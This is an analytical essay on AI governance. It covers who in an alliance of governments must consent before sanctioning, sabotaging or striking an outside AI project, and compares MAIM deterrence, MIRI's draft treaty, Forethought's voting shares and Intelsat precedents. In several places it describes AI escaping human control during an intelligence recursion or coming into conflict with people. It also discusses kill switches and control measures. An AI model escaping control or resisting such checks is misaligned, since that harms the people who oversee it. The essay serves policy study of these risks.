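# Who must consent before an AI alliance acts against an outside AI project

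## The decision an alliance would face

Governments that ally to build or control advanced AI may have to decide whether to act against an AI project outside their group. Their options range from trade sanctions to sabotage and armed attack. Writers on AI and international security disagree about who should have to consent before the alliance uses any of these measures.

Suppose nine governments run a joint AI project. They share its costs and results, and each has promised to train no frontier system outside it. Two of them then report that an outside project, run by a non-member state or company, is months from an intelligence recursion. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out AI research without human direction, and each generation builds the next. The other seven have not seen the raw intelligence behind the report.

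*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats advanced AI as a national security problem, argues that if people start a recursion at full speed, they will lose control of it by default. If the owner does keep control, the recursion could yield superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and with it lasting dominance over every other state, so everyone outside the project loses in either case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the same danger seriously but considers it uncertain whether a superintelligence would come into conflict with people at all.

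The two members' report is also less precise than it sounds, because a recursion has no clear starting point. AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that Rendall and colleagues think the early stages have arguably begun, so "months away" is a judgement about how fast the remaining human direction will disappear. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. All seven governments have to decide how much to rely on the two members' judgement.

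### What the nine could do

Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile measures on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the gravest. The mildest is espionage, which only gathers information about the project. Next is covert sabotage, which damages the work while hiding who did it, and perhaps hiding that there was an attack. An overt cyberattack comes third and disrupts the project visibly. Fourth are physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The gravest measure is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

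This ladder describes one state facing a rival, and its steps would work differently for an alliance of nine. Espionage has probably already happened, without a vote, by the time the nine meet, since the two members must have obtained the information in their report somehow. Covert sabotage depends on secrecy, and the risk of a leak grows with each government that votes on it. A strike no longer needs secrecy once it has happened, but all nine may then face retaliation, including any that voted against it.

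The ladder omits sanctions, which belong near the bottom. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding governments and would exclude from AI-related trade any country that keeps training frontier models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, and more cheaply.) Sanctions don't destroy anything, but they work slowly and in the open. They also require more cooperation than sabotage, which one government with capable hackers can attempt alone. If a supply of chips passes through five other countries, a government can't cut it off unless those countries join in.

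The group could also ask to inspect the project before acting against it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections, and they want inspectors to separate projects that could upset the balance of power from data centres that only serve customers. An inspection would help the seven doubters most. Asking for one would also warn the outside project that someone is considering stopping it.

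### Preemptive and preventive action

Strategists distinguish two kinds of first strike, preemptive and preventive. Preemptive action answers a threat that the attacker judges to be imminent, such as an enemy army about to cross the border, while preventive action answers one expected later. The AI literature uses the terms loosely. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues use both "preventive sabotage" and "preemptive attack" for much the same kind of act. "Preemptive" has become a general name for sanctions, sabotage or strikes meant to stop a project before it succeeds. This broad usage does little harm until somebody has to justify the act, because the justification depends a good deal on the timing of the threat.

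Most of the cases people discuss are preventive in the strict sense. The paper cites two Cold War precedents: Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither country was about to attack.

The nine governments are in a similar position. Training an AI system is not an attack, and the outside project would harm them only if it started the recursion, the recursion worked, and the owner then misused the result or lost control of it. Yet waiting until the harm is close would be too late because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent.

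A government that wants to act can reply that a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to prevent the harm is near, even if the harm itself is not. On that reading, a project three months from recursion might already qualify. The reply has some force where the harm would be irreversible, but it stretches the meaning of "imminent" a long way. Any government that fears losing its chance to act could say the same about any rival, and that fear is the usual motive for preventive war.

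It is unclear whether states would fight such a war over AI. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give reasons for doubt in this case. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate the programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's best systems were clearly already improving themselves rapidly. That situation would be the closest to a preemptive case. The nine governments are not yet in that situation, since they have months to act and are relying on a report from two members.

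### Consent is not legality

People debating attacks on AI projects often fail to separate two questions: whose agreement the alliance's own rules require, and what makes the attack lawful towards the target.

Whether the allies have consented to a strike and whether they have a legal right to carry it out are separate questions. If all nine governments vote for a strike, no member can complain that the others bypassed it, but the vote gives them no right against the state whose data centre they destroy, because that state never signed their treaty. Conversely, one member might have a good claim of self-defence and still break its promise to the other eight by acting without a vote. The UN Charter recognises self-defence and Security Council authorisation under Chapter VII as grounds for force against another state, but not the agreement of one's allies. A claim of self-defence also weakens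 the further off the threat is, so the difference between preemptive and preventive action matters here.

How hard it is to act legally and to get the members to agree depends on the measure. A government is generally free to stop selling chips to a customer unless it has promised to continue, so an embargo raises few legal problems, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting the members to agree. A strike raises serious legal problems and is also hard to agree on. If the outside project is a company whose home government wants it stopped, that government can close it under its own law, and the alliance may have nothing to authorise.

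### The rules a group could adopt

A consent rule says whose agreement a decision needs. The nine governments could choose among these:

- One member is enough, so that either of the two governments that raised the alarm could act on its own.
- A majority of members decides, which means five of the nine, or six if the treaty asks for two thirds.
- A weighted majority decides, with votes in proportion to something like investment, so that a government holding more than half of the shares could carry a simple majority by itself.
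- All nine must agree, or at least not object, and each therefore has a veto.
- A body outside the group, such as the Security Council, must approve before anyone acts.
- A member or the group may act at once but must then submit to an after-the-fact review, which checks whether the action was justified.

A treaty can combine these rules. It might let a majority impose sanctions but require all nine members to approve a strike, or let one member act in an emergency and face a review within weeks. A treaty that leaves the matter out in effect adopts the first rule on the list, because each government keeps whatever freedom to act it had before it joined. The two most alarmed governments will then decide for the rest.

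The two alarmed governments need to persuade three of the other seven under a simple majority rule, but all seven under unanimity, including any that borders the target or trades heavily with it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No group of governments appears to be running a joint project to build AGI. The idea has been around for some time and is often called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2025 that policymakers had shown less interest in it than in a national American project.

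The closest thing to such an alliance is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported. It will work on frontier models and is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, with initial funding of over a billion euros, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Seven governments with a shared frontier laboratory resemble the nine in the hypothetical, but the founders' stated aim is to rely less on American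 and Chinese suppliers, which is very different from policing what those suppliers build.

The agreements that governments and companies have reached this autumn concern the signatories' own conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact, with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. No foreign government is a party, and neither account mentions a power to act against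 non-signatories.

The Paris Call of 9 November has governments among its signatories, so it is the better place to look for such a power. The text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), contains three commitments: a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accountability for everyone involved in building and using them, and the sharing of information about incidents. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", meaning their own. The signatories come closest to joint action in hoping that rapid alerts will help them "formulate collective responses to emerging threats". The text does not specify what a response might be or who would approve it, and the signatories see value only in exploring whether a standing mechanism for cooperation would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc,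 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth.

Even the membership is slightly unclear. The Dutch government lists nine governments, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, which relies on a Canadian statement, lists six and notes that the call remains open to new signatories. If two signatories learned tomorrow that an outside project was close to a recursion, they would have a channel for warning the rest but no procedure for deciding what to do next.

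Britain wants to bring international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027 through a proposed Manchester Compact, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). In "We need to draw a line in the sand", the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November that the compact would aim for human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These aims do not include action against outsiders, though governments could still add to them. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further towards a common institution by calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body has only been suggested, but it might one day judge whether an outside project is dangerous.

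An alliance that includes both leading AI powers also looks unlikely. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Any joint project governments form in the next few years will therefore probably leave out at least one of the two. The outside project that most alarms its members may well be on the territory of a nuclear power.

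### Five views

There are five serious views on who must consent. The most permissive is that any threatened member may act alone. This fits most easily with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The second view is that some kind of majority is enough, so no single member can block action, and the third is that every member must agree. The fourth is that an outside body should decide instead of the alliance. The last is that nobody should authorise attacks, whatever the vote.

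Much of the disagreement is about how much warning the alliance would have. Someone who expects days of warning will not want nine cabinets to debate an attack, while someone who expects a year can wait for them. People also disagree about whether it is worse to wreck a harmless project on a false alarm or to miss a threat that nobody can undo, and about whether an attack would stop a determined builder or only delay the project and push it into secrecy. The burdens may also fall unevenly, since an attack may need one member's intelligence and another's airspace, and the retaliation may hit a third that voted no. A more basic disagreement, which better forecasts would not settle, is whether nine governments that chose one another have any right to decide what a tenth may build.

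## The view that any threatened member may act alone

On this view, one member may act alone because an outside project would threaten each government separately. Whether the project's owner keeps control of the AI or loses it, the danger is the same however the other eight governments vote, so a government that takes it seriously may see no reason to ask permission before protecting itself. Israel acted on its own authority when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

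MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' theory, bases deterrence on this separate motive. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including weapons that defeat a nuclear arsenal. Its rivals could not rely on its good intentions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the theory, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

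Major powers also have the means to act on this fear, at least for now. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer can therefore expect its project to be disabled as soon as any one capable rival finds the risk unacceptable, so it has to satisfy even the most worried of them.

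MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a rival threatens to act before anyone has been harmed, and the builder holds back because it expects to lose its investment. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest version needs no treaty, though they think more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

### What a vote would do to the threat

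Suppose two of the nine governments are ready to sabotage the outside project and the other seven are undecided. If either of the two may act alone, the builder has to reassure both of them. If the alliance needs a simple majority, the builder can ignore those two and persuade five of the other seven not to vote for sabotage. If the vote must be unanimous, the builder has to win over only one government. A trade deal or a loan might be enough, and the builder could offer it while the nine were still debating.

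David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It lists seven general conditions for successful deterrence, including that the target believes the deterrer has both the capability and the will to act. A required vote leaves the two alarmed governments as capable as before, but it puts their will in doubt because they could not promise to carry out their threat.

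Another argument is that no voting rule would restrain a state that fears for its survival. This depends on whether MAIM is a prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects or a recommendation that they do so. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for never making clear which they mean. If MAIM is a prediction, a threatened state will act whatever it has signed, and a voting rule only ensures that it breaks a treaty by doing so. A recommendation would need the further argument that the alliance is better off when its members are free to act alone.

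Hendrycks and colleagues also briefly mention joint off-switches, which would let rivals shut a project down without attacking it. A switch would be less destructive than sabotage, but someone would still have to decide who may use it. It works like MAIM if any holder can use it alone, but gives each holder a veto if all of them must act together.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, describes two possible designs. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's. Alternatively, manufacturers could build new AI chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval. If the chips needed every government's approval, any one government could stop them by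 withholding it. Both designs require access to the hardware, so they would do little against an outside project that had kept its rivals away from its chips.

### A treaty that allows solo action

Scher and colleagues leave these switches out of the treaty text and rely on force as a last resort. Their draft would ban superintelligence worldwide under a coalition led by the United States and China. Abecassis, who had criticised MAIM in April 2025, co-wrote the draft that November. He and his co-authors kept the idea that one state may act alone, but they tied it to a threshold that is easier to monitor and added conditions.

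Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is building or about to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The target may be inside or outside the coalition, and no other government has to agree. Scher and colleagues justify this by appeal to the right of self-defence. Article XII also declares superintelligence anywhere on earth a threat to all parties, so every member counts as threatened.

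The acting party may use force only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A MIRI post about countries that stay outside the agreement describes a gradual escalation from sanctions to cyber interdiction and then to seizing or disabling hardware. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.

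The attacker must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, explaining the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The attacker must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, or when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the equipment. It may also stop if it decides that the threat has passed. The coalition's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

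The other parties promise in return not to answer a measured Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions, and not to treat it as aggression. Article I also commits them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-member states. If the nine governments adopted these rules, either of the two alarmed members could attack the outside project based on its own reading of the evidence. The other seven would already have promised not to impede the attack, even though they had never seen that evidence.

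The requirement of credible evidence, apparently the main safeguard, is fairly easy to meet because Article II defines any unauthorised AI development above the draft's training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. An attacker would therefore need evidence of a large unauthorised training run, but not evidence that the run was close to producing superintelligence.

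This rule has an advantage, because intelligence agencies can find a large chip cluster much more easily than they can judge what a model will be able to do. But it would make almost any frontier developer outside the coalition a possible target, even if its home state had never accepted the limit.

### Inspections need consensus but strikes do not

The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for the Council's "proactive" decisions and lets each member veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates monitoring. The Council may invite other parties to join a debate, but they have no vote. Article X also requires consensus for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

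| Step | Who has to agree under the draft |
|---|---|
| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both the United States and China |
| A sale of AI chipmaking equipment to another party | Every member of the Executive Council |
| A challenge inspection | Every member of the Executive Council |
| A Protective Action, including a military strike | Only the party that takes it |
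| A finding that a Protective Action was unjustified | Apparently every member of the Executive Council |

Two governments must therefore approve a medium-sized training run, while a member can decide alone to launch an air strike on a data centre.

The veto over inspections matters less for a project outside the coalition, because only the parties have promised to admit inspectors. An outsider could turn them away whatever the Council decided. Inside the coalition, the veto creates a serious problem. Suppose Washington suspects a Chinese laboratory and Beijing vetoes the inspection. Washington then can't send inspectors, but it is still allowed to attack if it considers its evidence credible, even though an inspection might have shown that evidence to be wrong.

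Supporters of the draft could answer that fear of an attack will persuade Beijing to let the inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to secure inspections in much the same way. But this works only if the suspected government fears a strike more than it dislikes inspectors, and a nuclear power may doubt that anyone would dare to attack it.

The consensus rule could also obstruct the review after an attack. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. If that finding requires consensus, either founder could block a finding against itself. The consensus rule covers "proactive" decisions, a term Scher and colleagues do not define, so it may not apply to a verdict on a past attack. If it doesn't, the draft has no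 voting rule for such a verdict. None of the draft's fifteen articles requires a member to step aside when the Council judges that member's conduct.

A recusal rule would not solve much while the Council had two members, because China would then be the only judge of an American strike. Adding members would help only if the Council also stopped deciding by consensus. Otherwise each new member could veto a censure, and an attacker would need only one ally on the Council to escape it.

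The founders' vetoes also affect when an attack must end. The coalition can stop a Protective Action by certifying that the threat is gone, but a founder carrying out the attack could apparently block certification by withholding its agreement in the Council, or by vetoing the certificate if the Technical Body issued one. Unless the target gave up or destroyed its equipment, the founder would decide for itself when to stop.

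A deadlocked review would also leave it unclear whether the promise not to retaliate applies, because that promise covers only attacks that meet the conditions of Article XII. If the Council can't decide whether an attack met them, each party has to judge for itself. The attacker will insist that the promise applies, and a party that suffered damage may well disagree.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for spelling out the threat of force, which similar agreements often leave implicit. They think clear incentives make the treaty more effective, and an explicit text lets them add limits against misuse. They also concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. This is a good reason to prefer their text to a treaty that says nothing about force, under which members would be just as free to attack but would have no duty to explain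 themselves. The public statement would at least give other governments a specific claim to check. But the review would restrain the two founders least, and they are probably the members most able to carry out a strike.

### Whether the builder knows where the line is

MAIM's critics mostly ask whether the threat would deter anyone. Some of their objections become stronger once several allies may each act alone.

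A threat works best if the builder knows what will trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, so a builder can keep advancing without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Abecassis argues in an essay for MIRI that if rivals wait until AI systems are doing AI research by themselves, they will have very little margin for error. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can extend its abilities considerably after the main training run.

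Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research is a usable line, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unclear, but nobody has tested it by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with deliberately ambiguous lines and let governments clarify them through continuing talks.

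However, the power grid is a poor guide to an alliance, because a single government drew that line. If nine governments may each act alone, the builder faces nine vague lines and is safe only behind the strictest. Even if eight governments accept a project, they cannot promise that the ninth will leave it alone. This also weakens deterrence, because a builder has less reason to stay behind a line if doing so doesn't protect the project.

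### Whether governments can read the evidence

Governments may also misjudge a project even when the line is clear. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025, partly because it relied on better algorithms and needed less hardware than its American competitors. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying can raise tensions too, because an agency that watches a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

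Arnold describes both false alarms and missed threats. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or it might overlook a new model architecture and respond too late. If each side also expects the other to attack as soon as its own project looks close to success, both have a reason to strike first.

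*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) for the think tank RAND, also warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real but say the race for superintelligence would create them with or without MAIM. They argue that inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would make the race less volatile.

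No voting rule will make a foreign data centre easier to understand, but the rule does determine what happens after a member misunderstands one. If one government can start an attack alone, its mistake is enough to cause one, even if the other eight members' intelligence services have good reasons to disagree. Under a majority rule, the mistaken government would at least have to persuade some of the other members.

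Abecassis considers the plan to obtain inspections through threats circular, because a state has to threaten an attack to get inspectors in, but without inspectors it may not know when the threat should apply. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with what each state can do alone, including espionage, and to develop into international verification later. That would avoid the circularity, but governments would be threatening one another when they knew least about one another's projects, which is also when acting alone would be most dangerous.

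### Whether the builder would stop

Even a builder that believes the threat might keep building. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that halting would hurt a state about as much as being attacked, because it would lose its AI programme either way.

Let *V* be what the builder gains if it finishes the project, *p* the chance that an attack stops it, and *C* any damage the attack does beyond ending the project. Ignoring running costs, carrying on is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, while stopping is worth zero. If *C* is zero, carrying on is better unless the attack is certain to succeed. Even if the attack has a 90 per cent chance of success, *C* has to be more than a ninth of *V* before the builder does better by stopping. For a government that expects either world dominance or subjugation, *V* is enormous, so *C* would have to be enormous too.

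Abecassis doubts that *p* would be high. Developers can restore a saved version of a model after sabotage, and their hardware may be spread over many sites. His essay for MIRI draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects continued, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited, but he had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He concludes that states relying on MAIM would probably have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, with a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

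Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a builder that refuses to stop. The builder would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research, and it might switch to methods less dangerous than a recursion. If it ignored repeated sabotage and every demand for talks, its rivals would have ample proof of its intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would go that far.

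The spending on defences does make carrying on less attractive. But the threat of "next steps" works by raising *C*, and a large *C* probably means hostilities beyond the data centre. One government could start those hostilities alone, but its allies would find it hard to stay out.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state that wants to attack may fear the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard AI training as a normal activity and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, so an attacker would have to overcome a strong presumption against attacking.

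Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side must know who attacked and be able to strike back. They argue that a builder that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could not identify the saboteur.

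Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with RAND about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to a bid for total dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. Their answer is persuasive if the project really is a bid for dominance, but when any member may act alone, the member that attacks makes that judgement itself.

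Two of the RAND critics have since worked on other ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) also proposes resilience as a way to deter conflict.

### The partners who did not agree to the attack

These exchanges are mainly about a builder and the rival that wants to stop it, but in an alliance the attacker also has partners. If one of the nine governments sabotages the outside project, the host state will know that all nine share an AI programme and probably some intelligence, so it will have little reason to believe that the other eight knew nothing.

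Secrecy makes this worse because an unidentified saboteur leaves all nine members under suspicion, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage still deters. The injured state might retaliate against whichever member it could hurt most easily. The joint project's data centres would be an obvious target, and they might be in a country whose government had opposed the sabotage. By the reasoning of MAIM, the injured state could call the attack self-defence, since nine states were building advanced AI together and at least one of them had just disabled a competitor.

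The solo rule also lets a member decide on an attack without bearing all of the consequences. A distant or nuclear-armed government may expect most of the retaliation to fall on others, and so attack too readily. But all nine members benefit if a real threat disappears, so each may wait for another to take the risk, and then no one may act.

A defender of solo action can reply that a hostile superintelligence would do the partners far more harm than any retaliation would. The reply is strong if the attacker has judged the threat correctly, but the seven governments that never saw the raw intelligence cannot check whether it has.

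The defender can also point out that partners may consent in advance. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party accepts, by signing, that the others may take Protective Actions. This is consent to a rule, though not to a particular strike or the evidence for it. A government that changed its mind would find it hard to leave, because withdrawal requires a year's notice and the surrender or disabling of its large chip clusters, and the departing state could still become a target. The promise not to retaliate protects the attacker only from its partners, so the outside state may still retaliate against any of them.

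## The view that no single member should be able to block action

If any member may act alone, the others can suffer retaliation for an attack they never approved. Giving every member a veto would prevent that, but it would also let any one member protect the outside project. Supporters of majority decision want to avoid both outcomes by letting the group bind its members, either by a vote when a threat appears or by a treaty that settles the response beforehand.

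A government may refuse to act for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as an election or pressure from the builder. Suppose each of the nine governments has a 10 per cent chance of refusing for such reasons, independently of the others. If action requires unanimity, these refusals would block it 61 per cent of the time. If it requires a two-thirds majority, at least four governments would have to refuse, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. The true gap would be narrower because real refusals would not be independent. A builder that can frighten one small neighbour can probably frighten several.

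A veto also lets the last government to agree ask its partners for something unrelated in return, such as a larger share of the joint project's computing time. The partners will concede more as the outside project gets closer to a recursion. If six votes are enough, they can seek the sixth from another member.

None of this settles how large the majority should be, or how to count votes among governments as unequal as the United States and New Zealand.

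### Two thirds of what?

The research group Forethought has a fairly detailed proposal, though it expects to be wrong about the specifics. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Equity would determine voting power. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would share another 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Companies and individuals would share in the profits but have no vote.

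A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. A country that loses this standing loses its profits, its access to the project's models and all AI-related trade, so the vote on its standing is in effect a vote on sanctions.

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. In the draft treaty, major decisions, including enforcement of the project's agreements and rulings on good standing, need two thirds of the vote share. The draft does not provide for sabotage or strikes. Forethought mentions attacks on data centres only as a threat other countries might make if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

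How many partners Washington needs for a two-thirds vote depends on which shares count towards the total.

| Shares counted in the total | US share of the vote | What the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| All equity (100 points) | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Founders' shares and the 10 points for countries in good standing | 67.5% | Nothing |
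| Founders' shares only (67 points) | 77.6% | Nothing |

On the first count, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67 points, a third of a point more than they need. If one of the eight dissents, the United States needs votes from countries that bought in later. It could also act without any of the other founders if later buyers with 14.7 points agreed.

On the last two counts, the United States needs nobody else's consent. It can pass a major decision alone whenever at least 22 of the 100 points are left out of the total, which could easily happen. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the 10 points for countries in good standing probably carry no votes. Companies would then have to buy at least 12 of the 23 points on sale to prevent this. On the day the project opens, before any of those points are sold, the United States would decide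 alone unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total.

Even if all the remaining equity carried votes, the other countries would together have 48 per cent, which is too little for a simple majority, let alone two thirds. Under Forethought's weights, the United States is therefore the only one of the nine founders that keeps a veto. If Britain and Japan were the two governments raising the alarm, they could not get sanctions without American agreement.

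Forethought's summary of the proposal includes a second test, which also requires at least two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would then have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block the decision. The draft treaty text omits this test, and without it the United States might not have to persuade any other founders.

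The omission matters most for action against outsiders. Where Forethought sets out the founders' test, its examples of major decisions are the values given to the AI, the release of model weights and deployment. Only the treaty text lists enforcement and good standing as major decisions, and it leaves out the test. It is therefore unclear whether five allied governments, or none, must agree before the project cuts a country off from AI trade. The omission would be easy to fix in the draft, but the founders would probably find the clause one of the hardest to negotiate.

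The eight smaller founders could not outvote the United States, but Forethought's proposal includes two safeguards intended to let them make the project useless to it if it tried to seize control. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders.

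### A veto that expires

Forethought took its model from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. But according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree.

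For some of those decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months, but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

An AI alliance could likewise lower its voting threshold over time. Its nine members might require eight votes for sanctions in the first two weeks after an alarm and six after that. A doubtful government would have time to examine the intelligence, and the builder would gain only a short delay by bribing it. Waiting sixty days to lower the threshold would be too long if the outside project were a few months from a recursion.

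Intelsat's members could decide by majority vote, but they took most of their decisions unanimously. A government that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle for a concession beforehand, so a majority rule can lead to more agreement than it requires. But a member that opposes sabotage will be harder to win over with a concession, because it may face retaliation if it loses the vote, whereas a member that lost an argument at Intelsat got a launch schedule or a contract it disliked.

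### Agreeing on the response in advance

By the time the nine vote, the builder knows which governments are undecided and can lobby them. Amadori and colleagues (2025) would avoid this by having governments commit to a response before they know whom it will target. Their proposed agreement is for middle powers, states that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor make the superpowers stop racing. Without it, they argue, these states are left with a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope it still respects their sovereignty after it wins.

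The agreement would set red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. From the start, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed a line, members would tighten the export controls. For more dangerous research, they would move to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so outsiders would know what to expect, and any retaliation would be spread across the coalition instead of falling on the government that moved first.

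Members must join the sanctions, but apparently none is obliged to use force. They would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would permit them to claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. A strike would still depend on somebody being willing to carry it out. The recognition would not bind a superpower outside the agreement.

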